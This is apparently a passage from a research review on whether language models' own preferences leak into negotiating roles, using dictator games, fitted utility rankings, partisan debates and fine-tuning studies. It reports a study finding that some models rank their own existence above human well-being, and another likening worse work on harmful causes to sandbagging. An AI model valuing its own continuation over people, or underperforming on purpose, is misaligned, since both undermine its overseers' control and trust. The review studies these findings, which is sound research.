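An even split is a sacrifice only if the model values the money as its own. If the model treats the money as belonging to a user it is working for, the same split serves that user poorly. The model may also treat the prompt as a story and answer as a decent character would. Prompts that assign no goal don't show which interpretation the model has adopted.

A model that gives money away to please the user should be most generous when the user is the other player. In the table, Maverick fits this pattern, offering 20% to the user and 2% to an imaginary Player B. The Mistral Small models offer more to Player B than to the user, so no single explanation covers all ten models.

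In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) varied the value of 100 game points from one cent to $10,000 and the player's yearly income from $17,000 to about $216,000. The choices of the three models they examined hardly changed. A person who gives up 100 points worth a cent might well hesitate when they are worth $10,000. This stability suggests that the models treat the sums as part of an exercise, although a firm rule about fair shares would have the same effect. Cook and colleagues also found that the size of the pot made almost no difference, and they count this as a sign of consistent preferences, though a habit of answering "half" would be just as consistent.

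Researchers can't safely assume that a model treats points as desirable when it hasn't been told to. In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) listed three options with neutral labels, worth 5, 10 and 20 points, and set no goal. They measured how likely the model was to continue a sentence about each option with the word "best", rotating the labels and the order. Only five of the 19 models showed a clear tendency to favor options with more points. These models are now old, and larger ones did better, so the problem may be smaller today. Calling an option best is also different from choosing it. Still, a researcher who names a sum without setting a goal should check that the model favors the larger sum.

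### How much fairness the offers reveal

Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model dislikes unequal shares. If *p* is the share that the model offers, they assume that it values the offer at

*v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)*.

The first term is the share the model keeps. The coefficient *α* measures its dislike of keeping more than half, and *β* its dislike of keeping less. If the model is offering less than half, raising the offer by one percentage point lowers its share by one point and narrows the gap between the players by two points, which is worth 2*α*. The model should therefore offer half if *α* is above 0.5 and nothing if *α* is below 0.5.

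The researchers report their estimates of *α* as logarithms. Converted back, the estimates range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Maverick's, which is 0.17. Gemma always offered zero, so the method gave no estimate for it. The estimate for people, from a review of experiments, is near 0.42. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

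The direction of this result is believable because most of the models gathered around half, but the offers don't determine its size. The analysis makes the chance of each offer proportional to *exp(v(p)/λ)*, where *λ* measures the noise. The predicted offers then depend on only two numbers, how steeply *v/λ* rises below an even split and how steeply it falls above one, which aren't enough to determine *α*, *β* and *λ*. For example, *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2 predict the same offers as *α* = 1.5, *β* = 1.5 and *λ* = 0.4. The offers can show that *α* is above 0.5, but not how far above.

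A fixed pot also makes it hard to distinguish a model that dislikes inequality from one that wants the largest total, a difference that matters in bargaining. The total is the same however the players divide it, so a model that wants the largest total has no reason to favor any split. Leng and Yuan instead offered a choice between two allocations that could differ in total, with each player receiving 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. If the model gets 400 points either way and the other player gets 400 or 600, a model that dislikes inequality will choose 400 for the other player, while one that cares about the total will choose 600.

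Eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, dating from 2023 and 2024, each completed 1,200 runs. Most gave some weight to the total payoff, generally more than to equality, although two had a marked aversion to unequal payoffs. Larger or newer GPT and Mistral models were less selfish, while larger or newer Llama models were more selfish.

The two preferences lead to different deals. In the hiring negotiation from the first section, a model that prefers equal splits would meet in the middle on vacation and starting date, while one that prefers a larger total should look for the trade that earns both sides more. An even split of $100 doesn't show which preference a model has.

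### Changing the story, the character and the activations

To test how firm the even split is, Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as other problems with the same payoffs. In one, a currency trader can sell a position at the full market price or offer a buyer a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader still gets the full price. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. In two versions about a rent reduction, OLMo 2's offer fell from about half to 22% and 6%, while Gemma's rose from zero to 12 or 13%.

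The models' written reasoning suggests that the new stories work partly by keeping them from recalling the academic literature on the game. But the stories also introduce goals. A trader wants a profit, so a discount that nobody needs looks like a mistake rather than an act of fairness. One of the rent prompts even has the model predict what the landlord will do instead of making a choice. The lower offers therefore don't prove that the original fairness was superficial, because the new role may have given the models a preference.

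In another version, the user has leftover yen and wonders what discount to offer a best friend or an acquaintance. Whether the buyer was a best friend or an acquaintance made no measurable difference in any of the five models tested. If concern for the other person explained the generosity, the friend should get a better price.

Playing a character had little effect on most models' offers. The researchers took 60 fictional people from a dataset published by Nvidia, which gave details such as age, city and occupation, and told each model to answer as one of them. The choice of character explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma's offers, but at most 6% in any other model. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, still offered 45% and justified the offer in accounting terms.

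Leng and Yuan found a similar contrast between describing a person and stating a strategy. Age, gender and donation history barely affected their models' choices, while a line such as "try to maximize own payoff" shifted them in the expected direction. This suggests that a model's preference can persist when the prompt describes who the model is, but change when the prompt gives it a goal. This may not hold for every game, since Wang and colleagues found that personas often changed decisions about fairness, trust and risk.

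Cook and colleagues also changed the models from the inside. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" in one and "fair and equitable agent" in the other. They recorded the difference in activations, *Δ*, and added a multiple of it while the model answered a new prompt. If *fₖ* is the calculation at step *k* and *gₖ* is its result, the steered model computes

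*gₖ′ = fₖ(gₖ₋₁ + sΔ)*.

A positive *s* pushes the model toward self-interest and a negative *s* pushes it toward fairness. In the plain dictator game, positive values moved offers toward zero and negative values moved them toward half. Even Gemma made more equal offers when the researchers set *s* to an extreme value. They built *Δ* from the currency-trading story, so its effect doesn't depend on the wording of one game.

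This is good evidence that the models contain a usable distinction between selfish and fair conduct, but weaker evidence about why an unsteered model splits the pot evenly. *Δ* comes from prompts that tell the model what kind of agent to be, so adding it resembles giving the model an assignment through its activations instead of its prompt.

### Rankings fitted to forced choices

Researchers can avoid the question of who owns the money by describing two states of the world and asking which one the model prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They tested 23 models, which had to answer only "A" or "B". The prompts assigned no role and no points, so this method comes much closer to an unassigned baseline than the division games do.

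The researchers then looked for a utility function that could reproduce the answers. They treat the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]*,

where *Φ* converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. When one set of means and variances fits most of the answers, the choices are consistent with a single ranking.

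The fit improved as models grew larger. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and in the largest, the chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems that go beyond repeating biases from their training data, and report some values that the developers presumably didn't intend, such as placing the model's own existence above human well-being.

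Such answers may depend on the order and wording of the options. Cook and colleagues cite several critics who doubt that models have stable preferences. Among them, Ross, Kim and Lo found that framing and anchoring affect models' economic choices. Roberts and colleagues found that small models' preferences tended to follow the options' labels, though this tendency was weaker in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues account for the order of the options by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. Suppose a model answers "A" 90% of the time, whatever the options are. It will choose *x* in 90% of runs when *x* comes first and 10% when it comes second, for an average of 50%. The fitted ranking correctly treats this as indifference. However, if a model has a strong tendency to answer "A", averaging will also make a real preference look weaker than it is.

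The ranking also has to predict choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average, and never fewer than 89%. A model that answered purely by the position of the options would have produced a flat ranking, which could not have predicted its choices this well.

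That answers the objection about order well, but it only partly answers the one about wording. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are more consistent across variations of the same comparison. Yet a model could give one coherent ranking when asked which world it prefers and another when asked which policy a town should adopt. Success on held-out choices shows that the ranking is consistent under one form of question. A negotiation presents the same outcomes in a very different form, so the ranking may not carry over.

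### Whether a preferred outcome changes the work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether such a ranking affects anything besides further choices. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate passages from Chinese into English. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Some outcomes were policies, and others were saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality or of animals of a given species.

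Each of the 8,400 pairs contained two pieces of writing by the same model on the same task. One prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges favored the first version |
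|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An added plea for maximum effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The 95% interval for the overall figure is 48.7% to 53.6%, so a large average effect is unlikely. The plea for effort raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could recognise better work.

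The harmful outcomes were an exception. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that post-training had probably taught models to oppose, and removed the cases in which a model openly refused. The remaining work was worse than when the prompt named no outcome, especially in grant abstracts, where the judges favored it only 29.9% of the time. This suggests that the promised consequence does affect the models' work, at least when it is harmful. The researchers liken the effect to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but it could also be a softer kind of refusal that their filters missed.

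Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. This is a fair reading of their results, and it weakens the broader claims in *Utility Engineering*. A human who cared deeply about an outcome would probably try harder to win the money for it.

Zhou and Ackerman's result is weaker evidence against leakage in a negotiation. An essay is unrelated to the outcome that the sponsor funds, so the preferred outcome can only act as a reward for effort on something else. A negotiator chooses the outcome directly by accepting or rejecting terms, which is much more like the original forced choice. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026) that fits this distinction. Models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, while the effects on task performance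 were mixed or absent.

Together, the two findings suggest that a mild preference for the strict filter may leak into the model's decisions by making it quicker to accept that filter, but there is little reason to expect the model to argue noticeably worse for "no filter". If training has taught the model to treat pollution as a serious harm, its arguments could suffer too. It is unclear whether a factory without a filter would count as harmful enough, since the causes in the experiment were chosen to be bad.

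### Two models with no task

Developers also let copies of a model talk to each other without a task, to find out which topics they drift toward. This setup seems the least likely to induce a preference, because the prompt contains no options, payoffs or roles. However, the topics the copies reach don't show how the model would rank the terms of a deal. Copies that drift toward philosophy, for example, may have no tendency to accept a lower salary. Each copy also responds to what the other writes, so a small initial leaning can grow over many turns, and the result may reflect the exchange more than either copy.

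The method would be more useful for studying negotiation if the researcher gave the pair something to settle. Two copies could discuss which filter a factory should have, with no roles or points, and stop when they agree. Comparing their agreement with the answer each copy gives to a single question would show how much the conversation changes the choice. Some change seems likely, because seven of the eight models in Leng and Yuan's experiments acted more generously when they learned that the other player had behaved well, either toward them or toward someone else.

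### Which leaning could serve as a baseline

The even split is a poor general baseline for negotiation. It holds across pot sizes and most characters, but in several models it changes with the narrator, the story or the addition of a goal. If GPT-4o's even splits in the study by Wang and colleagues reflected a preference for equal shares that carries over to bargaining, the model should have proposed one-for-one swaps in the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues. Instead, it often offered more chips than it asked for. This contradicts the simple prediction, although the studies may have used different versions of the model and the chips had assigned values.

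Patience would also be relevant, since a negotiator has to decide when to stop holding out. Cook and colleagues tried to measure it by having models search for a job. A model received a wage offer each day, and if it accepted, it would earn that wage permanently. The prompt set a goal, such as maximising lifetime income, but left the model to decide how much to value the future. The researchers calculated a discount factor between 0 and 1 from the lowest wage that a model accepted. These estimates varied far too much to serve as a baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for nearly every model and prompt. The researchers conclude that preferences become less coherent as tasks grow more complex, and a negotiation over seven issues is more complex than a job search.

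Forced choices between specific outcomes look more promising, because they are consistent and researchers can ask about the actual terms of a deal. The questions should use the wording of the negotiation, and researchers should repeat them in other wordings to see which preferences stay the same. Aversion to serious harm is the other good candidate, since it affected the models' work as well as their choices, but few negotiations over salaries or car prices will involve it.

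To use either as a baseline for leakage, a researcher would have to measure it in the same models that later negotiate with assigned payoffs. None of the studies described in this section does this. Mazeika and colleagues measured rankings, and Zhou and Ackerman compared rankings with the quality of written work. Cook and colleagues come closest with their adviser prompt, which adds a goal to a choice the same models also made without one. But the dictator decides alone, so the comparison can't show what would happen to the even split if the other side could reject it and make a counteroffer.

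## Experiments that set the assigned role against the model's own leaning

To detect leakage, a researcher has to find out what a model prefers without an assignment, assign it a different preference, and see which way its choices move. A few studies have carried out most of these steps. The clearest case comes from political debate, which involves no points or deals.

### Republicans, Democrats and an unassigned American

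In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had language models play American voters. They used a model to write background stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. Each story gave the character a name, a life and a position on four issues on which a Pew survey had found the parties far apart: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. An additional "default" agent received only the instruction "You are an American". This agent is close to a baseline with no assigned role, although being American is itself a minimal role.

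The agents spoke in turn. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers asked every agent to rate from 0 to 10 how serious the problem was. They kept the ratings out of the conversation, so agents couldn't see each other's ratings or their own earlier ones. They ran each debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the ratings. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

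When a Republican, a Democrat and the default agent debated, the default agent held its position and the other two moved toward it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default agent leaned toward the Democrat, and the Republican gave up much of its original view. On illegal immigration, the default agent favored neither party, and the two partisans converged somewhere between their original positions.

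The Republican agent may have shifted only because it was outnumbered, so the researchers removed the default agent. The two partisan agents still shifted toward the view the default agent would have held. If they had only been accommodating each other, they should have met about halfway on every topic, regardless of the default agent's view.

The researchers also paired Republicans with other Republicans. These agents had no disagreement to resolve, yet they became more moderate, whether or not the default agent took part. Pairs of Democrats also moved toward the default view. People tend to do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised as they discussed government policy.

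The same-party debates are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that starts near the end of a scale has more room to move inward than outward. An agent whose character merely became less distinct would also seem to moderate. But this doesn't explain why Republican agents moved so much further when the default agent leaned Democratic. The agents also don't seem to have slowly forgotten their background stories, because they received them again at every turn and changed most in the first round.

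Alternatively, the Republicans may have been persuaded by better arguments. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite work by Chuang and colleagues (2023) in which agents tended to converge on scientifically accurate views. On climate change, drifting toward the model's default view would look the same as drifting toward the evidence. Taubenfeld and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing the model's default view.

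### Changing the leaning while the role stays the same

They did this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. They wrote ten neutrally worded questions about politics and had a model produce 90 more. They then asked an agent with a Republican background each of the 100 questions 20 times, and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

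The researchers then repeated the debates with the original background stories. All three agents, including the Democrat, now rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. Since the first round of training moved the agents away from the scientific evidence on climate, better arguments can't be the general explanation for the drift.

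This experiment is more convincing than a comparison between two companies' models, which differ in many ways, because the role text was identical and the two versions of the model differed only in the extra training.

The table shows how far the default agent's final rating of racism moved. The setting *r* controls how many adjustable numbers the training adds to the model. For the last row, the researchers added a training stage that taught the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones.

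| Version of Mistral 7B | Default agent's rating of racism | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuned, *r* = 16 | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned, *r* = 64 | 4.3 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned, *r* = 128 | 2.5 | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned, *r* = 256 | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuned with preference stage, *r* = 8 | 0.4 | 57.0% |

The model's politics probably did not change simply because training damaged the model. Its test score falls as its politics change in the middle rows, but in the last row, where the rating changed the most, the score fell by only two percentage points.

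The table covers only the default agent. The same figures for the Republican and Democrat agents would show how much of a given change in leaning persists despite the role text. The fine-tuning may also have changed the model's representation of how Democrats talk. A model that has just been fine-tuned to answer every political question as a Republican might write unconvincing Democrats for that reason alone. This would still count as leakage, but it would call for a different remedy, such as giving the model better examples of the role.

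### What a debate lacks

A background story gives an agent a starting opinion but doesn't require the agent to keep it. An agent playing a Republican who changes his mind after hearing a good case for climate policy hasn't necessarily stepped out of character. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drift departs from the assigned role.

A payoff table would show whether the model had kept to its assignment. "No filter" would still be worth 40 points to the factory company even if the company came to believe everything the town says about its air. If the company's model signed for the strict filter, it would have departed from its assignment, however good the town's arguments were.

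The ratings are also not binding. An agent that moves from 3 to 6 loses no points, and no other party has to agree to the change. Models might drift less in a negotiation because they can check their tables before accepting an offer, or they might drift more because the other side can refuse to sign until they give way. Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may not fully reflect how the agents behave even in the debate.

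Their method would be fairly easy to apply to bargaining. A researcher could train one copy of a model to favor strict filters and another to oppose them, give both the company's payoff table, and count how often each concedes. If the two copies were equally good at other negotiations, a difference in how often they conceded would be strong evidence of leakage.

### Later debates with an outside judge

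Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the exercise with five models, mostly newer: Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5. They replaced the topic of racism with abortion, and broad themes with specific questions. They also replaced the agents' self-ratings with scores from Mistral 7B, which rated each statement from 1 to 7.

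The researchers had told the two partisans to win over the neutral agent, and had told the neutral agent to listen to both sides. Even so, the Republicans again drifted toward the neutral agent, which kept its position and again mostly sided with the Democrat.

In the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents sounded more right-leaning in the early rounds if the Republican had spoken first. By the closing statements, the speaking order made little difference, so unlike the Republicans' drift, its effect seems to wear off.

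The researchers also measured what happened when they announced that the debate was ending. For each agent they calculated

*R = (middle − final) / (middle − first)*,

where *middle* is the agent's average score in the middle rounds. A positive value means that the agent returned toward its opening position, and a negative value means that it moved further away. The average for Republicans was −0.03 without an announced closing statement and −2.18 with one. If a Republican opened at 2 and averaged 3 in the middle rounds, a value of −2.18 would put its final statement at about 5.2.

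A closing statement is the closest equivalent in a debate to signing a deal, so it would matter for negotiation if models abandoned their roles at that point. But the figure divides by how far each agent moved in the middle rounds, so a few agents that barely moved can dominate the average. The researchers also asked for closing statements that reflected any shifts in opinion, so the Republican agents may have expressed a change of mind because the prompt invited one.

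One result from Bandaru and colleagues contradicts the earlier study. When agents of the same party debated each other, they hardened their views on some topics, much as people do. Bandaru and colleagues ran these debates only with Llama 3.2, and the new questions and scoring could each have contributed to the difference. Still, conversations evidently don't always move toward the model's own leaning.

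The models also differed in how well they adopted their assigned roles. DeepSeek R1 often failed to express its assigned politics, and its agents' scores stayed close together throughout. An agent that never adopted the Republican position couldn't drift away from it. Both studies used models from before 2026, so it isn't clear how far current models would drift.

### Greedy agents that settle for 60%

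Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, use a task closer to bargaining. Two agents divide $10. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses, the proposer can try again, for up to five rounds. If they still haven't agreed, both get nothing. The role text cast each agent as greedy, fair or selfless. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and two versions of Llama, played 2,700 games.

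Before making an offer, the agent chose a named strategy, such as proposing greedily or generously. The choice usually matched the assigned role. Greedy agents chose a greedy strategy for 896 of 899 opening offers, fair agents chose a fair one for 848 of 900, and selfless agents chose a generous one for 740 of 899.

The amounts fit the roles less well. Drawing on research with people, Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to claim at least 70% of the money and a selfless one to claim at most 30%. Greedy proposers claimed 60 to 64% on average. The researchers attribute the problem to how strongly agents carry out a strategy rather than which one they pick. They reached this view in an October 2026 revision, which removed comparisons with strategies that no agent had used. They hypothesize that training models to be cooperative keeps them from being fully selfish or fully selfless.

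Comparing 60 to 64% with 70% is unfair to the greedy agents, because the 70% norm describes an opening offer and the lower figures describe final deals. The researchers expected a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%, so two greedy agents could not both meet their norms. Greedy pairs still reached a deal in 93.7% of their games, and in each of those deals at least one agent fell short of its norm. Since both would have got nothing without a deal, giving way was the self-interested choice.

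The opening offers are a cleaner measure, and they also fell short. Greedy proposers missed their norm by 0.62 more than fair proposers did, apparently in dollars out of ten. Selfless proposers missed theirs by 0.58 more than fair proposers did, keeping more than a selfless person was expected to keep. Cooperative training would explain why greedy agents ask for too little, but not obviously why selfless agents give too little, whereas a pull toward the equal split would explain both.

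The scoring could produce some of this pattern. A greedy agent that claims 80% counts as meeting the norm exactly, while one that claims 60% counts as a dollar short. Random variation around 70% would therefore always register as a shortfall, and the same applies to selfless agents.

The word "greedy" also doesn't specify how much to claim, so an agent that claims 62% has arguably followed its role text. The study didn't include agents with no assigned belief, and Yadav and colleagues note that they didn't compare their models with versions that hadn't been post-trained. Their explanation for the shortfall is therefore still a guess.

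### A utilitarian assignment in a hospital

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources. Eight patients need some combination of intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, surgery and nursing hours. Over three rounds, each agent proposes an allocation and defends it. The first agent follows an assigned ethical theory and can consult documents for help. The second has no assigned theory in some runs, and in others is instructed to discriminate against certain groups of patients. The models were Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

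Each theory has its own metric. Utilitarianism, which here means saving as many lives as possible, is scored by

*sum over patients of (survival probability × share of needs met)*.

Agents assigned prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off, scored higher on this metric (5.541) than the utilitarian agents (5.170), which would be expected to do best on it. Chaki and colleagues take such results as evidence of a built-in bias toward prioritarian allocations, and connect it with earlier findings that language models lean left.

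If this were right, it would be leakage in something very like a negotiation. But the metric could reverse the ranking even if the model had no leaning of its own, because it counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of care. If two patients need nursing and their survival probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, an agent that gives all 80 hours to the first patient scores 0.9, while an agent that gives 79 hours to the first and one hour to the second scores 1.2. A utilitarian agent that concentrates care where it saves the most lives will therefore score lower than an agent that gives everyone a little, as an agent concerned for the worst off might well do.

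The utilitarian agents also lacked information that their assignment required. The metric uses exact survival probabilities, but the agents saw only four broad bands. They couldn't tell a patient with a 21% chance from one with a 49% chance, because both were labelled "low". This should affect the utilitarian agents most, because their theory depends on those chances.

The scores are higher than the described method should allow. The researchers say they drew each survival probability at random between 0 and 1, so the probabilities for eight patients should add up to about 4 on average. The metric can't exceed that total even if every need is met, yet 5.170 and 5.541 are both averages over 50 groups of patients. Either the probabilities or the calculation must differ from the published description.

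The unassigned agent's behavior is also evidence against a fixed prioritarian leaning. Its final allocation scored 5.052 when it negotiated with a utilitarian and 5.454 when it negotiated with a prioritarian. This difference of 0.402 is slightly larger than the difference between the two assigned agents. If the unassigned model had a strong view of its own, its allocations should have varied less from one partner to another. It seems mostly to have gone along with whatever its partner proposed.

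Agents given other assignments were also outscored on their own metrics, though not always by the same group. On a standard measure of inequality, where a lower score means a more equal outcome, agents assigned to equality scored 0.264 and those assigned to an ethics of care scored 0.131. A bias toward prioritarianism alone doesn't predict this result.

The obvious control is a negotiation in which neither agent is assigned a theory. Chaki and colleagues describe such runs but don't include them in their main table of results. If two unassigned agents scored about as high as the prioritarian pair on every metric, the case for a built-in leaning would be stronger, although the problem with token amounts would remain.

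### Points against pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?*, used a much simpler game with the explicit goal of scoring as many points as possible. In some versions, they told the models that the option with the most points also brought pain. In others, they told them that an option with fewer points brought pleasure. They then raised the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure.

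Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points in at least one version once the intensity passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the painful option at every intensity. The researchers relate the experiment to debates about whether models could be sentient, but avoiding the painful option can count as a preference here whether or not they are.

The design has much of what the debates lack, because the assignment ranks the options and a model that departs from it scores fewer points. Raising the intensity also shows roughly how many points a model will give up, much like the estimate of 18 points for the strict filter.

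It is less clear that the preference is the model's own. Nobody told the model to avoid pain, but when a prompt attaches pain to an option, the model may reasonably treat this as one of the rules of the game. A baseline with no assigned goal would keep the pain and remove the points. The researcher could also replace "pain" with an invented word and describe it only as a penalty. A model responding to the idea of pain should then stop avoiding the option, while one following a perceived rule would still avoid it.

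### Teaching a cooperative model to be selfish

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to replace a model's economic preferences. They first had GPT-4o play three games that other researchers had run with 112 people.

The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player moves after seeing what the first has done. In one version, if the first player has cooperated, the second can cooperate, which gives both players 45 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10. A selfish second player should therefore always defect. People in this position cooperated 15% of the time, and GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time. When the second player instead got 75 points for cooperating and 80 for defecting, the rate for people rose to 50%, while GPT-4o's changed little, rising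 to 98%.

GPT-4o's generosity was conditional, since it almost never cooperated after the other player had defected. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 did not change how generous it was.

Lu and colleagues summarised the choices with a utility function. Leaving out one small term, it is

*utility = own points − envy × (points behind) − guilt × (points ahead)*.

The estimated guilt weight was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. In the example above, a player who defects is 80 points ahead. For GPT-4o, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 ≈ 41, which is less than the 45 from cooperating. For people, it is worth about 71.

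The researchers warn against treating these weights as the model's true preferences, and the estimates seem to vary. An undated summary by three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, gives GPT-4o a guilt weight of 0.67 and an envy weight of 0.18, compared with an envy weight of 0.035 in the 2026 paper.

GPT-4o's cooperation does not count as leakage when the prompt only describes the points. Lu and colleagues therefore added role text describing the agent as purely self-interested. Cooperation remained high, which is closer to leakage, because a self-interested player would choose 90 points over 45. But such a description may be a weak way to assign self-interest, since Leng and Yuan's models responded more to a stated goal than to a description of who they were.

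The excess cooperation also doesn't appear in all models. Under the same instructions, o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models that reason before they answer, almost never cooperated, although they still accepted offers in the ultimatum game.

### What 400 examples changed

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o in two ways, each time with 400 examples of the prisoner's dilemma. Each example gave a new set of payoffs, worked through the calculation and ended with the best choice according to

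*(1 − κ) × (points expected against a typical person) + κ × (points expected against a copy of oneself)*.

In one version, *κ* is 0 and only the agent's own payoff counts. In the other, *κ* is 0.5 and half the weight goes to a Kantian consideration, how the agent would do if everyone acted as it does. The table shows how often each version made each of four choices, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

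| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Own-payoff version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other player has cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal offer in the ultimatum game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The own-payoff version learned never to cooperate as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, the position that the examples covered most directly.

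The Kantian version still cooperated most of the time, but it now responded to the payoffs. If two copies both cooperate when they move first and defect when they move second, each gets 10 or 90 points depending on its role. The roles are equally likely, so the average is 50. This is more than each copy gets from mutual cooperation if that gives 45 points, and less if it gives 55. As the second player, the Kantian version cooperated 32% of the time when mutual cooperation gave 45 points and every time when it gave 55. The original GPT-4o cooperated at least 90% of the time in both cases.

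The lesson carried over poorly to the other two games. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then decides whether to give some of it back. A selfish player would keep everything, but the own-payoff version returned money in 55% of cases. It returned money more often when keeping it earned 90 points (66 to 82% of the time) than when keeping it earned 80 (24 to 40%), the opposite of what we would expect from an agent that wants points.

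In the ultimatum game, the trained version of GPT-4o rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with only 10. The original GPT-4o had accepted that offer about half the time, so on this choice the training made the model worse at pursuing its own payoff.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the own-payoff version always cooperated when it moved first, although it would have done better by defecting, given its stated beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues suspect that their examples included too many cases in which the first player should cooperate. The model may have learned the moves in those examples but only part of the preference behind them.

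The estimated guilt weight fell from 0.61 to 0.22 in the own-payoff version and to 0.44 in the Kantian one, although the training examples for both were based on a weight of zero. Some of the original leaning may have survived, or 400 examples may have been too few to teach the new preference properly.

### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues also tested the retrained models on tasks unrelated to the training games. In one, a self-driving car had to either sacrifice its passengers or hit a group of pedestrians. All three versions answered every time that the car should save the pedestrians, so retraining did not change this moral judgement.

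The own-payoff and Kantian versions of the model differed in how they rated their willingness to buy different cars. For a car that saves the most lives, the own-payoff version gave a rating of 87.5 out of 100 when a coworker was riding along and 20 when the passenger was a family member. The Kantian version gave about 66 in both cases. The researchers interpret the own-payoff version's ratings as self-interest. But the model was told to imagine itself in the car both times, so a self-interested buyer should have preferred a car that protects its passengers in both cases. The own-payoff version rated its willingness to buy that passenger-protecting car at 0 when a family member was on board.

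The pricing task is closer to negotiation. Two sellers set prices for 300 rounds without exchanging messages. The competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the average price was 1.84 for two copies of the original GPT-4o, 1.73 for two own-payoff copies and 1.64 for two Kantian copies. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, in the same order.

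GPT-4o's cooperativeness therefore seems to have carried over to a market, where it means higher prices for customers. The results for the own-payoff version are harder to interpret. Under the study's demand formula, each seller would earn about 33 per round at a price of 1.84 and about 31 at 1.73. The version trained to care only about its own payoff thus earned slightly less, because keeping prices high takes some restraint from both sellers. These averages may also be unstable, since each pairing had only three runs. In their summary, Chen and colleagues describe the own-payoff version as settling at the joint-profit price.

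Chen and colleagues report that the Kantian version's score for resisting prompts designed to get around its safety training rose from 0.22 to 0.84, although the retraining examples contained nothing about safety. The examples did include 400 worked calculations, and learning to reason through a problem before answering may well make a model harder to trick. If so, the retraining changed more than the model's preferences, and some of its new choices in the games may come from more careful reasoning.

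### Where the leaning sits

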